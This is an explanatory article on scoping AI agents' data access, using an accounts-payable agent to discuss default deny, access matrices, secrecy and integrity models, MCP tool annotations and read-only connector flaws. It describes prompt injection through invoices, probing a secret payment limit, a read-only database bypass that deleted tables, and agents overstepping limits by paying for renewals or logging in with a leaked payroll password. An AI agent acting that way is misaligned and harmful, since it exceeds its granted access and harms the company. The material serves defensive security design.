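# Data access scoping for AI agents: read and write permissions, and the rule that unlisted systems are unauthorized

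## What an access scope is and the principles behind it

An access scope is a written list of the systems that an AI agent may use. Each entry names one system and designates it as read, write or read-write. Any system without an entry is unauthorized, even if the agent can technically reach it. This follows the rule of default deny, under which a request fails unless an entry allows it. An AI agent here means a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using tools, which are functions it can call to read from a system or act on it.

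Take an accounts-payable agent, which a company uses to deal with the bills its suppliers send. Its access scope has four entries:

- invoice mailbox: read
- purchase-order database: read
- accounting ledger: read-write
- payment-request queue: write (each request also sends a notice to the supplier)

For a routine invoice, the agent opens the message, looks up the matching purchase order, records the bill in the ledger and adds a payment request to the queue. Payroll is not listed in the agent's access scope, so the agent has no permission to open it, even though it may well be on the same network as the ledger.

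### How an agent reaches company data

The language model at the centre of an agent produces text and nothing else. "The model never runs anything on its own" is the plain statement in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Other software does the running, in a cycle:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
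2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs (the purchase-order lookup, say, with an order number).
3. The application carries out the call on the real system, presenting a credential: a key, password or token that the system accepts as proof of identity or permission.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
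5. The model asks for another call or gives its final answer.

*Function calling* describes much the same steps for OpenAI's models. The agent goes through the loop at least four times for the routine invoice above, once for each system.

The useful place for access control is between the second step and the third, when the tool call is only a request and software can compare it with the access scope before anything happens to the ledger. The company that deploys the agent cannot always intervene at that point. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually sees those calls only after they have finished. For these tools, the company's main decision is whether to enable them in the first place.

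The credential also belongs to the third step, and the model doesn't need to see it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends credential managers that issue short-lived tokens and keep their use outside the agent's context window, the text the model works from at any moment. The guide also warns that a harness, its term for the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools and surroundings, does not by itself isolate the agent, so isolation has to be built in.

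In the fourth step, whatever the agent reads becomes part of the input to its next decision, so a supplier's email ends up in the same context as the company's own instructions.

### A clerk, a program and an agent

Companies have long controlled access to their accounts without a theory of agents. OpenAI explains what has changed by comparing how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice workflow. The employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to continue or ask someone. The software applies fixed validation rules and stops when an invoice fails them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

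Then a document-signing subscription nears expiry, and invoice processing will stall without it. The employee recognizes that renewing it means a new contract and escalates. The software halts because its rules don't cover renewal. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it finish the job, and try to pay for it.

This example is only an illustration, and it somewhat overstates the employee's reliability, since clerks do renew things they shouldn't. Still, a company could give a clerk fairly loose access and rely on the clerk's judgement, or give a program loose access and rely on its fixed path. It can't count on either with an agent, so the permissions themselves have to limit the agent's actions more tightly.

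An access scope sets the outer limit of what an agent may do, but it doesn't determine whether a particular act inside that limit belongs to the agent's task. In OpenAI's example, the vendor and the amount may both be acceptable, but the legal commitment falls outside the task. The accounts-payable agent would have the same problem with a renewal payment, which would pass through the payment-request queue. The agent may write to that queue, and nothing in the four entries distinguishes a renewal from an ordinary bill.

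### Three principles from 1975

An access scope depends on least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation, three principles much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists them among eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error to what the program can access. Their second reason, which people quote less often, was that if few programs hold a given privilege, an investigator who suspects misuse has few programs to audit.

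The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber agencies wrote together, describes a scenario similar to the accounts-payable case. To avoid friction, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews the permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action. An attacker who took over the four-entry agent couldn't access the contract repository or approve payments. Least privilege limits the damage to what the agent's job allows, but in accounts payable that still includes falsifying the ledger and filling the queue with bogus requests.

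Fail-safe defaults is the principle that access decisions should be based on permission, not exclusion, so the default is no access. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and argued for it by comparing how mistakes are discovered. If the company forgets to list the purchase-order database, the agent fails on its first invoice and somebody complains within the hour. If the company instead lists forbidden systems and forgets payroll, the agent processes invoices as usual, and its access to payroll could go unnoticed for years.

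Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, so the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Designers like to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such proposals examined sceptically, because the remembered result becomes wrong as soon as the authority changes.

This old problem recurs with agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only once, at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision later. In their example, a customer-support agent keeps using cached authorizations after an attacker has compromised a scheduling component, and so reaches account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Even without an attacker, the accounts-payable agent could keep writing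 to the ledger after the company withdraws its write permission at noon, because its software last checked at nine.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules. They believed a design that broke one deserved a careful second look.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a model of permissions general enough to cover almost every scheme then in use. Its objects are the things that need protection, such as files, and its domains are the entities that have access to them. Lampson's examples of domains include a program running in a particular mode and an individual user. The access matrix A has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and the cell A[d, x] lists the operations that domain d may perform on object x.

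Domain d may perform operation r on object x if and only if r is in the cell A[d, x]. In Lampson's example, when a program tries to read a file, the file handler checks that cell for "read" and refuses if it isn't there.

Here is a small matrix for the invented company, with two human employees for comparison:

| | Invoice mailbox | Purchase-order database | Accounting ledger | Payment-request queue | Payroll |
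|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts-payable agent | read | read | read, write | write | |
| Purchasing manager | | read, write | | | |
| Payroll clerk | | | read | | read, write |

The agent's access scope is its row in the access matrix, with the empty cells left out. Payroll needs no special rule to block access. Its cell is empty, so it permits no operations and every request fails.

Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, and Lampson noted that storing all of it would be impractical. One alternative is to give each domain a list of the objects it may use, which is the form an access scope takes. Another is to give each object a list of who may use it, called an access control list. Many business systems store user permissions this way. A company that keeps both kinds of list records the same permission twice, and the two records can differ.

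The matrix also defines who can change it. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add permissions anywhere in that object's column, and a mark Lampson called the copy flag lets a domain pass a permission on to others. The accounts-payable agent has neither. If it owned the ledger or payroll, it could add permissions to its own row, and the table would do very little to limit it.

### Why agents strain the principles

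Under the principle of least privilege, a designer grants only the permissions a job requires, which presumes that the designer knows the job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines this assumption for agents. The developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of tasks, selects permissions to match and shows them to the user at installation. Anyone with the code can check whether the app needs those permissions. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so there is no such code to inspect.

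Their example is a browser agent working in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The user asks it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. For this, the agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written these permissions before the user made the request. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. Clearing the agent's context first would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the context means working out the new permissions while it contains text from untrusted sources.

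An accounts-payable agent is an easier case, because invoices resemble one another and the company can list the four systems in advance. But the list has to cover every invoice the agent will ever handle, so it grants more access than most invoices need. For example, an invoice that matches no purchase order needs no payment request, but the agent can still write to the queue.

The difficulty with complete mediation is finding a point where a check makes sense. Some agents work through clicks and keystrokes on a screen, and a rule about clicks can hardly separate reading a ledger from changing it. A tool call that names its operation is much easier to judge. The model can't be the judge, however. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a checker that correctly refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time leaves the remaining 1% for an attacker to exploit, and they suspect that provable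 defences built on a probabilistic component may be impossible. Including an access scope in the agent's instructions is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace a check by ordinary software at the moment of the call.

The other source of strain is prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a fraudster might send the invoice mailbox a bill whose small print tells the agent to record new bank details for a supplier.

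Agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they find while working, so Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it is hard to make them ignore instructions from anywhere except their user. A tool's documentation is outside text, for example, but an agent can't use the tool unless the documentation changes its behaviour. An agent summarizing one GitLab issue may also discover that it depends on another and sensibly summarize both. This differs from an attack in where the prompting text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing where text came from. Whoever draws up an access scope therefore has to ask whether each permission would be tolerable if a stranger chose the agent's next step.

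### The advice of the cyber agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say it is critical to follow the principle of least privilege. They say organizations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, since simplifying or eliminating the process may carry less risk.

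Read literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks would probably rule out the accounts-payable agent, which writes in the company's books and starts payments. But the same guidance recommends human approval and special short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents never took such actions. OpenAI, which sells agents and has an interest in their wide use, assumes companies will let agents handle invoices, and sets the limit where a routine payment becomes a new commitment. The agencies' method for grading risk leaves some room for this, since they ask organizations to classify each agent action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, looking up a purchase order and adding a payment request carry different risks, even when the same agent does both.

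## What read, write and read-write permission each allow

Read permission lets the agent receive information from a system. Write permission lets the agent add, change or remove records in a system, or make the system do something. Read-write permission allows both on the same system.

Reading mainly threatens confidentiality. Once the agent has looked up a supplier's negotiated prices, they are in its context window, and it can disclose them through any channel it can use. Writing mainly threatens integrity, meaning that records are correct and only authorized people and programs have changed them. It also threatens availability, meaning that people can use the system when they need it. A false bill damages the ledger's integrity, while ten thousand bogus payment requests could make the payment queue unusable for a day.

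### Why secrecy and integrity need different rules

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US military, set out rules for keeping secrets on a computer that people with different clearances shared. Their model gives every user or running program s a secrecy level L(s), and every file or system o a level L(o), with higher levels for more secret material:

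- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The reading rule prevents a program with a low clearance from reading secret files. The less obvious writing rule prevents a program that has read secret material from copying it into a less secret file, where people without clearance could open it.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, dealt with integrity a few years later. In his strict policy, I(s) and I(o) measure how far one can rely on a program or a file, and the inequalities turn round:

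- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

A program may not read information less reliable than itself or alter information more reliable than itself. A company needs separate sets of levels for secrecy and reliability. If it used one set for both, all four read and write rules would apply at once, and the agent could read and write only systems at exactly its own level.

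The accounts-payable agent couldn't do its job under either model. The invoice mailbox has low integrity because anyone can email it, while the ledger needs high integrity. If the agent has the ledger's integrity level, Biba's rules forbid it to read the mailbox. If it has the mailbox's level, they forbid it to write in the ledger. The agent also reads confidential purchase orders and then submits payment requests that notify suppliers, which Bell and LaPadula's model forbids because it amounts to writing somewhere less secret. Bell and LaPadula exempted trusted programs from this rule, but a language model that may follow instructions in a stranger's email is a poor candidate for that exemption.

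An access scope has no levels. It grants permissions one system at a time, and the four entries together allow flows that both models prohibit. The models are still useful for deciding what to ask about an entry, such as who can see the places where the agent writes if the entry grants read access, or who could have written the material the agent reads if it grants write access.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses similar labels, attaching security attributes to each agent, tool and database. Software outside the model checks the path that information has taken, then allows a call, blocks it or asks the user. No attack succeeded in their benchmark tests, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, the system assumes that the tools come from a trusted source. If a tool labelled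 read-only can in fact write, the check relies on false information.

### Write-only entries, and what read-write adds

The accounts-payable agent has write-only permission for the payment-request queue, so it can add requests but can't read the queue. The queue may also hold requests from other departments, with employees' expense claims and bank details, which the agent doesn't need to submit its own request.

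The drawback is that the agent can't check its work. If the connection fails just after the agent submits a request, it can't tell whether the request arrived, and trying again may pay the supplier twice. The queue's designers can prevent this by making the operation idempotent, so that repeating the same request has no further effect. For example, the queue could accept only one request per invoice number.

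A designation such as write-only describes an agent's access to one system, and applying it to the whole agent can easily lead to mistakes. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes an agent that manages the configuration of a company's servers. Huang calls the agent write-only because it doesn't need to read sensitive application data. But it also detects when the configuration has drifted from its intended state, which requires reading the configuration. Its access scope would therefore have a read-write entry for the configuration and no entry for the application data.

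Read and write permissions on the same system allow more together than they do separately. The agent can find a record, change it, read it again to see whether the change worked, and correct any mistake. The same abilities help an attacker who has taken control of the agent. An attacker with write access alone could add false bills to the ledger without knowing what else was there, but one with read-write access could find the largest unpaid bill, change the payee and copy the style of the surrounding entries so that the change didn't stand out. Huang lists such chains, in which the agent reads to find a weakness and writes to exploit it, among the main risks of read-write agents.

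If the agent copies an invoice line containing an injected instruction into a ledger note, it may read the instruction back weeks later, when the text appears to come from the company's own books. Biba's rules exist to prevent unreliable information from being treated as reliable in this way.

### Operations that don't fit their designation

A database query normally counts as reading, but it can call a function stored in the database that adds a row or changes a setting. Suppose the purchase-order database has a function that returns an order and also marks it as "seen by accounts". A query that calls this function looks like any other lookup, but it also stops the purchasing team from getting reminders about the order.

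On the web, too, a request to read can change data. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard for the HTTP protocol that browsers and websites use, defines certain request methods as safe, including GET, the usual method for fetching a page. "Safe" means that the client doesn't request or expect a change on the server, but a change can still happen. Under the standard, the owner of a resource is responsible for making sure that a GET request doesn't delete anything, even if the web address contains an instruction to do so. Developers sometimes ignore this rule, so an agent with permission only to read web pages could approve an order by opening the approval link in an email.

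An agent can also learn about a system by writing to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is part of the current specification of MCP, a widely used standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other systems. It recommends that applications pass a tool's error messages to the model so the model can correct its input and try again. This is sensible, but a write-only agent that receives a message such as "this supplier already has a request for €18,400 awaiting approval" learns what is in the queue.

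Even an "accepted" or "refused" response reveals information. Suppose the queue refuses payments above a secret limit, and the agent's only information is that the limit is one of 1,048,576 whole-euro amounts. The agent can halve the range with each attempt and find the limit in 20 attempts, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. These attempts would leave a trail of strange requests that somebody might notice. The specification requires servers to sanitize tool outputs and limit the rate of calls, which makes such probing harder but doesn't rule it out.

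A search designated as a read also sends information out. Suppose the agent checks that a supplier is genuine by searching the web for its name and bank account number. Whoever runs the search service now has the account number. An attacker could exploit this by hiding an instruction in an invoice to search a particular site for the company's latest purchase prices. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to catch such leaks. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, the search is a write to a less secret place, and an access scope should probably treat any search outside the company as both a read and a send.

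### When "read-only" holds

Access is read-only when the system that stores the data rejects every attempt to change it and the request itself can't carry company information to outsiders. A tool's name, an HTTP method or the first word of a query doesn't guarantee either condition. Reading still leaves small traces, such as a line in an access log, which most companies can ignore. Heavy queries are a bigger concern, because an agent that only reads can still slow a database down for everyone else.

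A connector labeled read-only may still allow writes. Anthropic published an early MCP reference server that was meant to let agents query PostgreSQL, an open-source database, without changing it. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how a request could end that transaction early and then write freely. The researchers demonstrated this by deleting every table.

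Giving the connector a database account with few privileges would have stopped the deletion, and Datadog's researchers recommend it in any case. Even with such an account, the researchers could still change the settings of a connection that several users shared and make other people's queries fail. An entry that was supposed to allow only reading therefore still allowed an attack on availability.

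The repair was slow. A security researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024, and a Datadog engineer reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the server's source code at the end of May and archived the server the same day, but left the downloadable package unpatched. In August 2025, people were still downloading that package about 21,000 times a week.

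OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists another database connector that didn't properly enforce its read-only mode. In September 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, disclosed two flaws in its own PostgreSQL connector. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) explains that the connector checked queries against an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here.

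AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a more alarming flaw. In the connector's default read-only mode, malicious content could make the database's host machine run operating-system commands if the company managed its own database and had given the connector's account unusually high privileges. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. AWS says the strongest control for both is a dedicated database role with only the privileges the agent needs, which limits the damage when a query gets past the connector's check.

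### Separating the operations inside "write"

The word "write" covers operations with very different consequences. Adding a note and deleting the ledger are both writes. The following division has eight operations, including export and execute, which people can easily overlook because they don't always alter a record:

| Operation | Example in accounts payable | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Add a new bill | Yes, until someone acts on it |
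| Append | Add a note or a correcting entry to a bill | Yes, by adding another correction |
| Update | Change the amount on an existing bill | Only if the ledger keeps the old amount |
| Delete | Remove a bill | No, unless there is a backup |
| Send | Notify a supplier | No |
| Export | Copy the supplier list to a file elsewhere | No, once someone else has a copy |
| Execute | Run a month-end program | No, as a general rule |
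| Administer | Give another program access to the ledger | The setting is, but not what happened under it |

Execute is the hardest of these to limit, because the program being run may perform any of the other operations. Administer is close to the "owner" permission in Lampson's matrix.

Microsoft recommends limiting agents by type of operation (read, write, export and administration). It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing when a workflow includes both gathering evidence and fixing problems, and extra approval before an agent deletes or exports data or changes privileges. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service carry different risks, even within one familiar service.

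The payment-request queue shows why the finer terms matter. Its entry grants write permission, but each request also sends the supplier a notice, so "write" here means create and send. The company can cancel a mistaken request before it pays, but it can't recall the notice.

The ledger entry, which used to be "read-write", could become:

- accounting ledger
  - read: supplier bills and their payment status
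  - create: new bills
  - append: notes and correcting entries

Default deny then blocks the other operations without anyone having to list them. The agent loses little, since bookkeepers commonly correct a recorded bill by adding an entry that reverses it. Someone who took over the agent could still enter false bills and misleading corrections, but couldn't change or erase existing bills, so an auditor would find the original entries alongside the false ones.

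The finer list takes more work. Four systems require eight yes-or-no decisions if the list covers only read and write, but 36 if it covers reading and eight other operations. For the mailbox and the purchase-order database, "read" is probably enough, as long as the permission covers only reading. How easily the finer terms can be enforced also depends on the agent's tools. If the agent has a single ledger tool that accepts any kind of edit, enforcing a rule that allows appending but forbids updating requires inspecting the contents of every call.

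### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

MCP has a small vocabulary of its own for these differences. The provider of an MCP server, the program that offers tools to agents, can attach annotations to each tool. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain the four yes-or-no hints on the project's blog:

- readOnlyHint: whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified. The default is no.
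- destructiveHint: whether its changes may be destructive and not merely additive. The default is yes.
- idempotentHint: whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe. The default is no.
- openWorldHint: whether the tool deals with outside entities. The default is yes.

By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that may write destructively and reach the outside world. These defaults don't block anything, and the maintainers report that applications differ in how strictly they follow them. The four hints still apply, since the changelog for the July 2026 specification lists no changes to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

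The destructive hint roughly separates create and append from update and delete. No hint covers export, execute or administer. The read-only hint means only that a tool doesn't modify anything, so a web search that sends a bank account number to an outside company can be accurately labeled read-only. Only the open-world hint would indicate the risk to the application there.

The current specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool's provider writes its annotations, and a dishonest provider can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. An application that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then delete the files without asking anyone. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the Model Context Protocol's C# reference documentation, tells programmers never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

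During the original design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. This makes some sense because some hints are more dangerous to believe than others. Believing an unknown server that marks a tool as destructive gives the user an extra confirmation step, whereas believing one that marks a tool as read-only may remove the only confirmation there was.

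Even a trusted provider's claims can be wrong. A bug broke the read-only restriction in the PostgreSQL server from Anthropic, the company that created MCP. Tools also change. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain a write action after an update, and advises companies to block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. A company does better to record its own designation for each tool, using the annotations as a starting point for review.

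### Whether read-only agents are low risk

Companies often begin with read-only agents because little seems likely to go wrong. A read-only agent can't pay a fraudster or erase the ledger, and its mistakes can't damage the records unless a person acts on them.

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* builds this view into its ranking of agents. Its four grades, which AWS calls scopes, classify whole agents rather than list permitted systems. Scope 1, "no agency", covers agents that are essentially read-only and follow a fixed workflow that a person starts. In AWS's example, an agent looks at two colleagues' calendars and suggests a meeting time, and a person books the meeting. Scope 2 agents can make changes with human approval. Scope 3 agents act without further approval once a person has started them, and Scope 4 agents start their own work.

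Huang objects to the phrase "no agency" because a read-only agent may still write its own queries, choose its sources and decide what is relevant. This can lead it to collect sensitive information that nobody meant it to combine. Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that examines millions of transactions a day without being asked. It can't block a payment, but it could leak customer records on a large scale or be used to map the company's data. Huang suggests limiting it to 100,000 queries an hour and raising an alert when one session touches more than 50,000 customer records. A thief could still take 50,000 records without triggering the alert.

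Huang nevertheless scores reading as the least dangerous operation. Read-only access scores 1, write-only 2 and read-write 3, and the risk score multiplies this number by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the agent's independence. The fraud agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, while a write-only agent that needs human approval for every action scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang describes the fraud agent as inherently lower risk than the write-only agent, which contradicts the scores. The formula also doesn't account for how sensitive the data is, so reading a canteen menu scores the same as reading medical records.

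OpenAI points out that reading may change nothing in a system, but a disclosure can't always be undone. The scoring leaves this out. Judged by reversibility, reading payroll could be worse than adding a wrong bill to the ledger, because a bookkeeper can reverse the bill.

Read-only access also tends to grow. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role because it's quick and the first task only involves looking things up. When they later want the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add write access without reconsidering the original role, which was already too broad. Read-only access is a good limit on damage to records, but it isn't a good measure of the risk to secrets, which depends on what the agent can read, how much of it, and where the information can go next.

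### The dispute over AWS's matrix

Huang's larger objection is that AWS's four grades mix up what an agent may do with how independently it does it. The fraud agent, for example, only reads, which suggests Scope 1, but it starts its own work, which suggests Scope 4. Huang proposes a grid that separates the two, with read-only, write-only and read-write on one axis and three levels of independence on the other.

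AWS itself distinguishes agency, the range of actions an agent may take, from autonomy, the freedom to act without human intervention, and it states that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. But in its matrix the two always rise together, from none to limited to high to full. AWS says the four grades describe architectures it identified in work with customers, and that each step up calls for stronger controls. It has also described the matrix as a way to match the strictness of controls to a system's autonomy. That is a reasonable use, and a company that wants a rough idea of how much supervision an agent needs may find four grades easier to use than nine. Huang is right on the narrower point, because the matrix has no natural place for an agent that reads widely on its own initiative.

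Huang's grid also has a limitation, because it assigns one designation to the whole agent. The accounts-payable agent has two read entries, one write entry and one read-write entry, so the grid would class it as read-write. That label would hide the fact that the agent can only read the purchase-order database. This restriction prevents a fraudster who takes over the agent from altering an order to match a false invoice.

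## Why a system missing from the list counts as unauthorized

The agent may perform an operation on a system only if an entry grants that operation on that system. If S is the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a system x and an operation r, the software that checks a request (x, r) follows two lines:

- if (x, r) is in S, allow the request
- otherwise, refuse it

The accounts-payable agent's four entries put five pairs in S, because the ledger entry grants both reading and writing. Suppose a supplier bills the company for 200 chairs, but the purchase order is for 180. While dealing with the invoice, the agent makes four requests:

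| Request | What the access scope contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the purchase order | Purchase-order database: read | Allow |
| Change the order from 180 chairs to 200 | Purchase-order database: read | Refuse |
| Look in payroll for the manager of the person who ordered the chairs | No entry | Refuse |
| Add a payment request for 180 chairs | Payment-request queue: write | Allow |

The refusals have different explanations. Somebody decided that the agent should only read the purchase-order database, so an attempt to change an order may mean that the agent has misunderstood its job or that a fraudster is steering it. Payroll may be missing from the list because somebody decided to exclude it or because nobody thought about it. Access is refused in every case, but the person who reviews the refusal needs to know which kind it was. OpenAI recommends that operators know which boundary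 blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

A good reason for a request doesn't authorize an agent to use an unlisted system. Payroll is a sensible place to look up somebody's manager, but if it isn't on the list, the agent isn't authorized to use it. The agent can ask a person instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers by default.

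### Counting permissions under a prohibition list

A company could instead list what the agent may not do. Under such a prohibition list, or deny list, the agent may do anything the list doesn't mention.

A list of permissions and a list of prohibitions can give identical results when first written. If the company has 40 systems, each with a read and a write permission, there are 80 possible permissions. The agent's access scope grants 5 and withholds 75. A prohibition list that names those 75 also leaves the agent with the same 5.

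Then the company buys a 41st system, a recruitment database full of job applications, and nobody updates either list:

| | Closed list of 5 permissions | Prohibition list of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 systems | Permits 5, withholds 75 | Permits 5, withholds 75 |
| 41 systems | Permits 5, withholds 77 | Permits 7, withholds 75 |

Under the prohibition list, the accounts-payable agent may now read and alter job applications, although nobody decided that it should. With n systems, each open to reading and writing, a prohibition list of p lines permits 2n − p operations. Each new system therefore adds two permissions, and ten new systems a year add 20.

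A company could keep the prohibition list up to date, but every team that buys software would have to remember the accounts-payable agent and all the other agents. With 12 agents, the recruitment database would require 24 new prohibitions. A line forbidding every system not mentioned elsewhere would solve the problem, but it would turn the prohibition list into a closed list.

These numbers only show which way each list fails when the company changes. They don't measure risk, since permission to write in the ledger is far riskier than permission to read the canteen menu. A closed list can also grant too much if it's out of date.

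### The case for prohibition lists

The main argument for a prohibition list is that a closed list obstructs legitimate work, especially when nobody can predict what the work will require. Suppose the finance director asks an agent to find out why the company pays its suppliers late. The cause might be in the invoice mailbox, the approvers' holiday calendar, the helpdesk tickets or the bank's records. Under a closed list, the agent may be refused access at each new lead and have to wait for somebody to add an entry. If it follows six leads in sequence and each approval takes half a day, the approvals add three days to the investigation. A prohibition list that named only payroll and the legal department's files would let the agent continue immediately.

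Blocking legitimate work can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that controls that make such work difficult can push users toward less governed alternatives. The finance director might get tired of waiting and paste the bank records into a personal chatbot account, where the company's access scope doesn't apply.

These are real drawbacks, but a prohibition list depends on its author foreseeing every dangerous system, which is harder in exploratory work because nobody knows where the agent will go. The company can instead give the investigating agent its own access scope, with read entries for a dozen likely systems and no write entries, and withdraw it when the investigation ends. Somebody has then decided on each system the agent can read, and it can't reach the recruitment database unless somebody adds it. The agent can still read a great deal, which threatens confidentiality, and it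 will still be refused access to systems it needs to follow some leads.

A prohibition list may be adequate in a test environment that contains only invented data. Where real payroll records and contracts are on the same network, the delay of authorizing each system first is probably worth accepting. OpenAI suggests that a team start with a clearly defined purpose and consider expanding the agent's capabilities once it has evidence that the limits work.

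A company can also use both kinds of list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, but they also recommend deny lists and explicit "do-not-do" rules. A prohibition on payroll looks redundant when payroll has no entry, but it becomes useful if somebody makes a mistake. For example, a hurried administrator might replace the purchase-order entry with "all finance databases: read", forgetting that payroll is one of them. The prohibition would still block payroll, provided that prohibitions take precedence over entries. With D as the set of prohibited pairs, the combined rule is:

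- allow (x, r) only if it is in S and not in D

In this arrangement, a prohibition can only take permissions away. If somebody forgets to add one, the agent still has no more access than the closed list grants.

### Being able to reach a system

An agent can often reach systems it isn't allowed to use. Suppose a technician mistakenly sent the payroll password to the invoice mailbox, which the agent is allowed to read. When the agent reads that email, the password enters its context window. If the agent then uses the password to log in to payroll, the payroll system will accept it and record what looks like an ordinary login. The login is still unauthorized, because the technician's mistake didn't add payroll to the agent's access scope.

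An open network path to a system doesn't add that system to the agent's list. A company's warehouse database may answer requests from any computer in the building because somebody set it up that way long before the company had agents. An internal dashboard may have no login page. A person could reasonably conclude that everyone may look at the dashboard, but the agent shouldn't assume this, since somebody may just have forgotten to add a login page.

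OpenAI applies the same principle to access a company has set up deliberately. A running agent's credential doesn't authorize it to do a task, and a connection to a tool doesn't permit every action the tool offers. This matters particularly for MCP, which exists partly so that agents can discover tools. OpenAI recommends a registry of approved tools and a gateway, a component between the agent and its systems that checks each tool call against policy. Without them, an unknown tool can become part of the company's regular operations because an agent found it.

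Calling a system unauthorized doesn't block access to it, and agents have entered systems that nobody authorized them to use, so the company still needs technical barriers. But the classification helps the company identify which access to block, and it makes the logs easier to interpret. An auditor who finds that the agent logged in to an unlisted payroll system can treat the login as a violation without first working out what the agent intended.

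### Copies, indexes and indirect access

The agent could also obtain payroll data without opening the payroll system, so the company has to decide what counts as the same system. The cyber agencies' guidance and OpenAI's guide don't define this. A workable rule is that each entry on the list covers one identified store or service with one responsible owner, and doesn't cover other places that hold the same data.

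Under this rule, a copy of the ledger is an unlisted system, even if the agent is allowed to read the original. The copy may be out of date. If it is a month old, the agent could conclude that the company still owes a supplier for a bill it paid last week. A test copy may also be open to outside contractors, who could then read anything the agent writes there. If the company wants the agent to use a copy, it should add that copy to the list.

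A data warehouse collects copies from many systems for analysis, so an entry that reads "data warehouse: read" may grant access to purchase orders, payroll and customer complaints at once. The entry should name the tables that the agent needs.

A company-wide search tool keeps an index of text from the documents it covers. An agent that searches for an employee's name might get back a line from a salary review and learn the salary without opening payroll. Access to the index therefore gives the agent partial access to every system the index covers. The tool should be left off the list unless it can limit its results to systems in the agent's access scope.

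**Indirect queries.** Suppose the payroll team posts total wages to the ledger as one line each month. The agent may read that line because the payroll team chose to put it there. Next to it is a "show details" button that makes the ledger fetch individual salaries from payroll. A simple check of the tool call would allow the agent to use the button, because the agent sends its request only to the ledger. But the request should count as reading payroll, because the agent's action causes the data to leave payroll. The ledger's owner can disable the button for the agent's account.

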